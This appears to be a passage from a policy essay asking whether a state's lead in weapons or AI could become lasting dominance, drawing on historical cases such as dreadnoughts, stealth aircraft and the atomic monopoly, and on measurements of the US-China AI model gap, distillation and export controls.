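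The other difficulty is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. Thousands of engineers may each hold a small piece of it, so a defector or stolen blueprints can't supply all of it. A country can even lose its own tacit knowledge. The United States lost the ability to make a material for its nuclear warheads, codenamed Fogbank, after most of the staff who knew the process had left. Recovering it took ten years and more than $90 million.

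Law also slows imitation. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a response to Gilli and Gilli, mentions export controls, patents and non-proliferation treaties, and points out that governments need such treaties because technical barriers alone aren't high enough. It also criticizes Gilli and Gilli for saying little about the arms trade, through which a state can obtain weapons it could not build.

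### Battleships, stealth aircraft and guided weapons

This table shows the time between the leader's first weapon of each type and its main rival's. The dates are for entry into service, except the bomb's, which are for the first test.

| Weapon | Leader | Rival | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battleship with all heavy guns | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
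| Stealth attack aircraft or fighter | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |
| Stealth fighter built for air combat | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | 12 years |

HMS *Dreadnought* had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and was faster than any of them. Germany was slow to respond. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, feared that costlier ships would break up his political coalition, so his navy ignored intelligence about the British design, and his policies held back German work on turbines. Gilli and Gilli find that Germany still matched the British ships within three to five years. At Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells hit, against 2.3 per cent of German ones.

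Britain stayed ahead by building more ships, and had 28 modern battleships at Jutland to Germany's 16. But its own innovation, *Dreadnought*, had made its large stock of older battleships obsolete along with everyone else's. The lead also didn't persuade Germany to give up its fleet. Talks in 1912 failed because Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in return. Germany did start to favour its army over its navy around then, partly because it couldn't afford to outbuild Britain.

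The American lead in stealth lasted much longer, although its scientific basis was public. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published mathematics that American engineers later used to design aircraft that reflect little radar. According to Gilli and Gilli, China acquired an F-117 stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999. Chinese hackers later took some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and from 2010 to 2015 China spent about $22 billion developing its own engine for combat aircraft. Its J-20 fighter still entered service with weak engines, troublesome flight software and a shape that radar could detect too easily. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) illustrates how reliable fighter engines must be: in a single-engine fighter, even a 0.1 per cent probability of engine failure is too high.

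Since that verdict in 2019, China has fitted better domestic engines to the J-20, unveiled another stealth fighter for its air force and, in December 2024, flown prototypes of what look like their successors. Outsiders can't tell how these aircraft compare with American ones, but it is much less safe to say now than it was then that China "has not caught up".

Gilli and Gilli's comparison also mixes two causes, the complexity of the weapon and the imitator's starting point. Germany in 1906 had world-class steel, gun and chemical industries, whereas China began work on the J-20 in the 1990s with experience mainly of Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the longer delay must come from that weaker start. Their example of Japan is better evidence for the effect of complexity. Japan led the world in much of high technology in the 1980s and had American help, but its F-2 fighter was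 no better than the F-16 it was developed from and cost at least twice as much.

The lead in precision weapons eroded faster. American aircraft used laser-guided bombs in large numbers over North Vietnam in 1972, and no other country could do the same for two decades. Satellite navigation and cheap electronics then made accurate guidance available to almost anyone. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, undated testimony to the USCC, a US congressional advisory commission, credits China's progress in weapons mainly to better manufacturing and to foreign technology, both bought and stolen. It lists missiles as one of the few areas where China's own applied research was already good enough. By late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, were firing guided missiles at ships in the Red Sea, though with Iranian help.

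The same country kept one lead for decades and lost another to a militia. How long a lead lasts seems to depend on whether a rival can get the important parts from civilian industry or a friendly supplier.

### Money, organisation and the spread of technology

A state can have a weapon without using it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes "adoption-capacity theory", which predicts who will adopt a military innovation based on how much money and organisational change it requires. The financial requirement depends on the cost of each unit and whether commercial industry already makes something similar. Organisational change is hardest for old organisations that define their task narrowly and rarely experiment.

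Expensive innovations that fit existing habits favour rich, established powers, while cheap but disruptive ones favour newcomers. If an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, few states will adopt it and the leader can stay ahead for a long time. Britain had the first flat-decked aircraft carrier in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers in groups as their main striking force. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet Horowitz finds that older armed groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it.

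Gilli and Gilli set out to refute the view, which they quote from Horowitz, that it is not difficult to copy specific technologies. Both theories can be useful, since a state may fail to build a weapon or may build it and then use it badly. But if Gilli and Gilli are right, a state that is behind should spend decades building up its arms industry, whereas Horowitz's theory suggests looking for an innovation that its rival's generals will resist.

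Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through their whole economy, rather than by dominating the newest industries. Before the First World War, Germany dominated the world market for synthetic dyes and had outstanding scientists, but the United States gained more because its firms widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and its colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American businesses put computers to more uses.

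Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply this reasoning to war in *Engines of Power*. They define a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, has many uses across many sectors, and delivers its full benefit only when other things change around it. For example, replacing a factory's steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the factory. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. The big effect on productivity came in the 1920s, four decades after the key inventions.

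Armed forces were about as slow to adopt new technology. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and British warships carried wireless telegraphs by 1900. But in 1914 the Royal Navy still had only a patchy global network, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about 15 years to integrate radio, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. Radar, perhaps the most important military use of the electromagnetic spectrum, came only with the Second World War.

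Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines, which appeared at about the same time but had few civilian uses. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. With electricity, by contrast, Russia was the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle, in 1904, but its armed forces could not build on this early success because they had no electrical industry to supply equipment and engineers. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

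Electricity's most important uses in war were communication and mass production, though writers in the 1890s and 1900s had expected rays that would destroy armies or blow up ammunition stores from afar. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914, and by the end of the war its factories were making 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology such as electricity gradually favours the state with a strong industrial base in it.

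AI may spread faster than electricity did. Electricity needed power stations, wiring and new factories, but AI can reach people through the computers and phones they already have. Pruet and colleagues estimate that about one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models, though ChatGPT did not exist four years earlier. AI that can do engineering could also take over some of the redesign and retraining that took four decades with electricity. Horowitz has suggested that commercial AI might spread quickly to armed forces everywhere and narrow the gap between them. Ding and Dafoe note that he also gives two reasons it might not: the most useful military systems could come from purely military research, and computing power could be too expensive for all but the richest states.

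These two objections to the comparison with electricity are separate, because faster spread between countries would shrink the lead, while faster spread within the leading country would give it more time to use its lead. Faster spread between countries has better support so far, since downloading a model is much easier than reorganising an army. Pruet and colleagues themselves suggest that organisations may be using AI much as early factory owners used electric motors, as a direct substitute for what was there before.

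If AI cut the time for full military adoption from forty years to ten, a state with a three-year lead would still be less than a third of the way through when its rival started. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that losing an AI race is much less frightening if the winner can't dominate the losers, because the losers may catch up in time.

### The atomic monopoly

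From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and nobody could doubt what one did to a city. Those years are therefore the best test of whether a technological lead makes other states obey. Yet in that time the Soviet Union consolidated its control of Eastern Europe, backed a communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. In 1946 it also rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which would have prevented it from building its own bomb.

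The American atomic monopoly was much weaker than it looked. The stockpile was 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) reports that the 50 bombs of 1948 were all unassembled, and that each took 39 men more than two days to put together. Only about 30 bombers, all in one unit in New Mexico, could carry them. The number of bombs was so secret that few officials knew it, and President Truman was shocked when he learned it in 1947. Meanwhile, the American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to 1.5 million.

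On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin, hoping to force the Western powers to leave the city or abandon their plans for a West German state. In July Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain as a signal, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The United States and Britain flew in over 2 million tons of food, coal and other goods, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American atomic monopoly had not deterred him from starting it. The monopoly may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport aircraft, though fear of even a non-nuclear war with the United States would also explain his restraint.

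Some people in the United States and Britain wanted to use the American atomic lead before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any potentially hostile country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Such calls grew after the Soviet test of August 1949. In 1950 the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for telling a journalist that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

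American military planners doubted that a preventive war against the Soviet Union would work. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but that the Soviet government would probably not surrender and its army could still advance into Western Europe. NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war for similar reasons and added that many Americans would find it morally repugnant. Even after a military victory, the United States would have to decide what to do with a ruined and hostile country. Truman said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

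The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than US officials had expected. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month. It was a close copy of the American design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others had passed to Soviet intelligence. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Soviet scientists would have succeeded without it, and for some time a shortage of uranium held them back more than a lack of ideas.

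The American nuclear monopoly is limited evidence about what an AI lead could achieve, because it shows only what one reluctant government did with a few bombs. A more ruthless government might have tried to dominate the world. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the United States might have been able to turn its monopoly into a singleton, a single power in control of the world, by building a large arsenal and attacking any rival nuclear programme. But the arsenal could not have grown large enough until near the end of the monopoly, and occupying the Soviet Union would have required the army that Truman had just sent home. The United States remained far ahead after the monopoly ended in 1949, and in 1950 it had roughly 300 bombs to the Soviet Union's handful. Yet that autumn China, which had no nuclear weapons, sent its army into Korea against American troops and fought them to a stalemate.

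### Whether nuclear threats have worked

*Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) examines 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change from another and threatened force. Because some episodes had several challengers, there are 242 challenger-target pairs, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. A threat counts as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

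Threats by nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and threats by other challengers 32 per cent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in all other cases. There was no significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers in a statistical model that controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors. American threats failed to free the crew of the USS *Pueblo* from North Korea in 1968 or the embassy hostages from Iran in 1979, although neither country had nuclear weapons.

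Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that nuclear weapons can destroy a disputed city but can't capture it. Using them would also provoke an enormous international backlash, and a state trying to change the status quo rarely has enough at stake to accept that. Targets know this, so they doubt the threat and refuse to give in. A state defending its own survival can make a much more believable nuclear threat.

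Matthew Kroenig, by contrast, examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that the superior side was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that his data come from a list of crises, most of which involved no coercive threat. For example, the list counts the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had threatened the other.

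Their results are also open to dispute. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* reports a reanalysis of the same threats in which the nuclear balance did matter. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* raise the problem that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could distort any comparison. The choice of which side counts as the challenger is also sometimes arbitrary, as in the Cuban missile crisis. Some scholars suspect that nuclear superiority is a handicap in a crisis, a possibility that the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023) raises.

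Downes and Glaser (2024) make the most useful criticism of both camps in *Compelling with the Bomb*, which is that most of the cases in these statistics have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They count only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened to use nuclear weapons. They judge three of these threats successful, those against Japan in 1945, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and against China during its border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969. Ten cases are too few to generalise much from, but they show that such threats sometimes work.

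Downes and Glaser also explain why nuclear superiority may appear useless. A weak state that expects a nuclear threat and isn't willing to risk it gives way before the crisis begins. The weak states that do enter a crisis are unusually determined, so the size of the arsenals no longer predicts who will win. This doesn't apply when the threat comes as a surprise. Japan didn't know about the atomic bomb when it decided to fight on, so the bomb suddenly changed its calculation.

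An AI lead that everyone can see may have most of its political effect quietly, before any crisis, and rivals have time to prepare for it. A weapon developed in secret could produce a sudden concession, as the atomic bomb arguably did in 1945, but the leading state must reveal the weapon to get that concession, and its rivals then know what to copy or counter.

### Winning battles and governing people

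Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear lasting control, which goes beyond securing an obedient government because it may mean ruling a population that doesn't want it. The United States led in stealth and precision weapons when it removed the governments of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, each within weeks. It then fought insurgents in Iraq for years, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments and occupiers won about four-fifths of those that began before the First World War but only about two-fifths of those that began later, even though their weapons had improved enormously. Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers per motor vehicle. More mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were foreign occupiers and armies whose opponents had outside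 support.

Lyall and Wilson think mechanised armies do worse against insurgents because they gather less information. Nineteenth-century soldiers travelled on foot, bought or took their food locally, and dealt with the inhabitants every day. Soldiers who live on large bases and travel in armoured vehicles are much less able to tell insurgents from civilians. They then punish the wrong people, which drives neutral villagers to the insurgents. Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 101st Airborne, which had fewer vehicles and patrolled more on foot, gathered better information and provoked less violence than the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry.

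The comparison is imperfect because the 4th Infantry had to control Saddam Hussein's home region. The historical trend also has other possible causes. Nationalism spread, rebels obtained modern rifles and explosives, and Cold War powers paid for many insurgencies. Before 1914, colonial armies could also massacre civilians with less protest at home. But none of these explanations suggests that better weapons alone would have restored the old rate of success.

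### What AI surveillance, officials and soldiers could change

Of these limits, AI seems most likely to weaken the information problem that Lyall and Wilson describe. An occupier could use software to translate intercepted calls, track phones and recognise faces, and so learn who belongs to an insurgent network without knowing anyone in the village. The security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried that authoritarian governments would use AI this way. In Xinjiang, the Chinese government has used surveillance software to help suppress unrest among the Uyghurs, but it also detained enormous numbers of people and hired tens of thousands of extra police, in a region it already governed. It is unclear whether software would help a foreign occupier as much, particularly if the inhabitants threw away their phones and smashed the cameras.

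An occupier would also need enough soldiers. James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, estimated in 1995 that the most difficult campaigns to restore order had needed about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, occupying China, with its 1.4 billion people, would take 28 million soldiers and police, far more than any state could recruit. Autonomous machines could in principle fill the gap, if the occupier could manufacture millions of them. Losing machines would cost money but turn few of the occupier's voters against the occupation. Machines also wouldn't refuse orders, whereas an elite Soviet unit did in August 1991, when coup leaders wanted it to storm the Russian parliament.

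AI that did the work of officials could reduce an occupier's dependence on local people. Britain could rule some 300 million Indians with a senior civil service of about a thousand because hundreds of thousands of Indians staffed the courts, police and tax offices. Gandhi's campaigns of non-cooperation were effective partly because those people could stop work. An occupier whose software kept the records and assessed the taxes would be less vulnerable to a strike by clerks. It would still need people to grow food and repair the water supply unless robots did that work.

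Armies of machines would also undermine the comparison with nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats fail largely because nuclear weapons can't seize anything and are too terrible to use. An army of machines could take a city without destroying it, so a threat to send one would be more credible. Such an army would also reduce the difficulty Truman saw in dealing with a defeated Soviet Union, though his moral objection would remain.

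AI could make weapons either easier or harder to copy. Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition in weapons design. If that stops being true, AI may learn much of the tacit knowledge that has protected the leader's weapons from imitation. A spy who stole the model would then get that knowledge too, which is far more than the Chinese hackers got from 50 terabytes of aircraft designs. The spy's country would still have to build the factories. But the leader's AI could also make its weapons so complicated that nobody without an equally good AI could copy them.

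Robot police would matter little unless the occupier could first get into the country. In 1948 the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, and American planners still did not think they could conquer it. Russia and China now have nuclear weapons and could use them before an occupation began.

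## How far ahead the leading country is in AI

The best American AI models are probably about six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The three-year lag in Amodei's comparison would be four to six times as long. The United States also has much more computing power, but China publishes more of the leading research and installs more robots in its factories.

The table shows that the ranking depends on what one counts. The model scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Caixin Global (2026) summarises Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The computing shares are from Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, and the robot figure is from an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

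| Measure | Ahead | Figures | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of the best model | United States | 65 to 47 | November 2026 |
| Notable AI models | United States | 50 to 30 | 2026 AI Index |
| Private investment in AI | United States | $285.9 billion | 2026 AI Index |
| Share of the world's AI computing clusters, by performance | United States | about 75% to 15% | May 2025 |
| Share of top research papers | China | 41% | 2026 AI Index |
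| Share of the world's new industrial robots | China | 54% | 2024 |

### Months behind

Most estimates of the lead start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025.

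The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result with its own tests. In May, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. It treats models like students sitting an exam. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. It gives equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

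In DeepSeek's own tests, the same model matched American models that were only two months old. The two sets of tests used different benchmarks. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, the scores were 44 and 78. The private test is better evidence because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen.

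CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. NIST, its parent agency, describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI, so it isn't neutral. But Epoch has no such mission, and the average gap it found is only a month shorter.

Even when analysts agree on models' scores, they can convert a gap in scores into months in several ways. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that one can count from the leader's last model below the follower's score, from its first model above that score, or from a trend line through all the leading models. For example, Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. Kimi came out over eight months after GPT-5, which scored just below it at 150, and five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored just above it at 153.5.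 The trend line, which rises 14 points a year, gives a lag of between six and seven months. The margin of error on Kimi's score, from 148 to 159, is wider than any of these differences.

The lag also depends on timing, since it is shortest on the day a Chinese company releases a new flagship model and grows until the next one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September. This may be one reason the think tank CNAS gives a range as wide as three to 12 months in a report on Chinese AI, translated in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026).

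The lag of open-weight models is a separate measurement. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run them. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, so the estimated lag also depends on the method used.

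China's lag and the open-weight lag are easy to confuse because the best open-weight models are currently Chinese. But China also has closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and American companies publish some open ones. The open-weight lag measures how soon any government or armed group with enough computers could have a capability, whichever country it came from.

Hacking is one of the more direct military uses of AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 scores as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware quotes what seems to be the same result as if it covered intelligence in general. It also says that the overall gap may reach nine months, but doesn't explain how it got that figure.

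### Four months and three years on the same scale

Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and another of its estimates is about 15 points a year. At either rate, a four-month lag equals about 5 points. A state three years behind in September 2026 would have had the best model of September 2023, GPT-4, which scored 125.8. The leader would have had GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167, 41 points higher.

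CAISI's results give a rough idea of how a lead on Epoch's index affects a model's chance of solving a task. Every 200 points on CAISI's scale triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4, so its odds are about 12 times as high. DeepSeek V4 is about level with GPT-5, which is 8 points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index. If 8 points on Epoch's index correspond to about 460 on CAISI's scale throughout, a 5-point gap on the index multiplies the odds by nearly five. If the trailing state's model solves a task half the time, the leader's model would then solve it about 82 per cent of the time.

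The trailing state can make up for a gap like that by trying more than once. If its attempts are independent and it can tell which ones worked, three tries give it an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, though the extra tries take more computing power and time.

The same calculation for 41 points multiplies the odds by about 300,000. That number is unreliable because it stretches the scale far beyond the models CAISI tested, but it shows that the gap would be qualitatively different. METR's tests suggest that GPT-4 could do software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes, and that GPT-5 could do tasks that take a few hours. Astra is 17 points above GPT-5. A state with only GPT-4 could not automate most of the work that its rival's AI could do, however many times it tried.

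Percentage gaps between models can be misleading. The 2026 AI Index puts the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by China Daily, part of the Chinese state press, puts the gap at about 3 per cent. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 is only 25 per cent below Astra. The units on such a scale are arbitrary, so a percentage difference is a poor guide to what either model can do.

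### Computing power and adoption

The American lead in computing power is much clearer than the lead in models. Segal's shares give the United States five times as much computing power as China, though they are from May 2025 and probably leave out machines that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), cites an analysis of what the two countries' main chip designers plan to produce. According to that analysis, Huawei's total output of computing power will be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

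Huawei's individual chips are also weaker. Tom's Hardware reports that its upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run inefficient chips. But Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that spare electricity can't replace advanced chips and memory that China doesn't have.

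Adoption is harder to rank. The Cipher Brief reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has over 100 million daily users and that Alibaba's Qwen models have over 700 million downloads. According to the CNAS report, Chinese models cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as comparable American ones. But Anthropic says businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed ones. Download counts don't show whether anyone did useful work with the models, and none of these figures measures military use.

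### How a lead leaks

The United States has had most of the world's AI computing power but has been only months ahead. This is partly because of distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation saves the developer much of the work of producing good answers itself. American companies forbid competitors to distill their models, but Anthropic says Chinese developers get around the ban with thousands of fraudulent accounts.

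Anthropic says it linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and others, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Business Times. In September, the FBI and two other American security agencies also accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from changes in the model's design.

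The best evidence that distillation matters comes from people who know the Chinese companies' plans. One of them told Reuters that better American safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* reports that Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models since OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to distil. Distillation helps a developer stay close behind the leader but is a poor way to get ahead, because the developer can distil only models it can access and the leader keeps working in the meantime. A government could largely prevent distillation of its best model by keeping that model secret.

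Chinese companies also obtain chips that the United States won't sell them. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A simpler method was to rent chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their main models in South-East Asian data centres, which was legal because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

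Theft of a model's weights would be the most sudden leak. The thief would have the leader's current model immediately, but would need enough chips to run it and would not automatically learn how to build the next one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to attack model weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the data centre. Anthropic does not mention stolen weights when it explains how Chinese developers have kept up, so theft has probably mattered less so far than chips and distillation. It could matter more if a government came to believe that the balance of power depended on a single model's weights.

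Anyone can obtain an openly released model without stealing it. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so open release now spreads mostly Chinese technology, including to American firms. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed too.

Tacit knowledge is hard to steal, but people take it with them when they change jobs. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States. But Qian cites research showing that, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The main Chinese AI companies pay about an eighth of American salaries, and their shortage of chips makes it harder to try out ideas. The movement of researchers therefore favours the United States, though a few well-informed people may be enough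 to pass on an important method.

### What export controls do

Since 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China its most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The equipment controls are meant to last longer. China cannot buy the machines that print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light, so its factories struggle to make good chips in large numbers. They also can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

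On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to chip rentals. An overseas data centre now needs a licence to provide a China-based company with advanced computing power above a threshold, which GSMinfo gives as the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also tightens licensing for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Some operators with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

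Anonymous sources familiar with the companies expect long delays. One said GLM-5.5 might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another said Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing. If each release were still as close to the frontier when it came out, doubling the interval would add three months to the company's average lag. The sources made these forecasts within days of the rule taking effect. Other Chinese companies could also fill the gap.

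The controls do little to stop the other leaks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation will probably affect some companies sooner, because distillation helps most in post-training, the later stage of refining a model for particular tasks. Limits on rented chips do more to slow pretraining, the long first stage of building a new flagship model. Anthropic adds that distillation itself requires some computing power, so a chip shortage makes it harder too.

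### Whether the United States could lock in a longer lead

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. To do so, they would have to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese use of foreign data centres and prevent distillation. Anthropic cited an estimate that the United States would then have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

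The paper doesn't explain how it gets from 11 times the computing power to 12 to 24 months, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that capability depends only on computing power, that the leader has *R* times as much as the follower, and that both increase theirs by a factor *g* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

ln *R* / ln *g* years.

With *g* = 4, a round number close to the recent growth of the largest training runs, a ratio of 11 gives a lead of 21 months. Segal's ratio of five gives 14 months, twice the average lag that Epoch measured. Distillation, rented chips, published research and good Chinese engineering may explain why the measured lag is shorter. Published research and good engineering would continue to help China under any controls, so 21 months looks optimistic. Anthropic expects AI that does AI research to widen the lead further.

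The Cipher Brief takes the opposite view, that export controls have "diminishing effectiveness". It says the gap has fallen from more than a year to two or three months despite them. It gives no source for the smaller figure, and both CAISI and Epoch measured a longer lag for Chinese models. Its better argument is that chip controls haven't stopped China from using AI throughout its economy, where a cheap, good-enough model may be worth more than the best one.

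Export controls may also push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and that China's chip factories remain far behind. DeepSeek and Z.AI are now working with Huawei to train on its chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

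Anthropic would gain commercially from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and it asks Congress to make clear that distilling models like its own is illegal. The reports of delays at Z.AI and Moonshot give some independent support to Anthropic's view that chips and distillation are important, but they don't show that a two-year lead is achievable. Even a two-year lead would be a year shorter than the one in Amodei's comparison.

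## Whether a small AI lead could widen

A lag of six to nine months would matter much more if AI improved several times as fast as it does now, because each month would bring more progress. People who expect a small lead to become decisive usually think this will happen once AI does most AI research.

A small AI lead could widen through a feedback loop. A developer would train a model and put many copies of it to work on research, proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. The copies would find more efficient algorithms, which get the same capability from less computing power, and the developer would use these to train a better model on the same chips. That model would be faster or better at research, and the loop would repeat.

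The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. People now commonly call this loop recursive self-improvement. In a 2026 note for METR, two of its researchers point out that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, or for research that needs no humans. The difference matters here because weak feedback would do little to widen a lead.

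### How faster progress stretches a lag

If the follower is *L* months behind and the doubling time is *d* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). The table applies this formula to a lag of four months, the recent average for open-weight models, and to the seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models.

| Doubling time | Leader's multiple, 4-month lag | Leader's multiple, 7-month lag |
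| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.26 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2 months | 4 | 11 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 |

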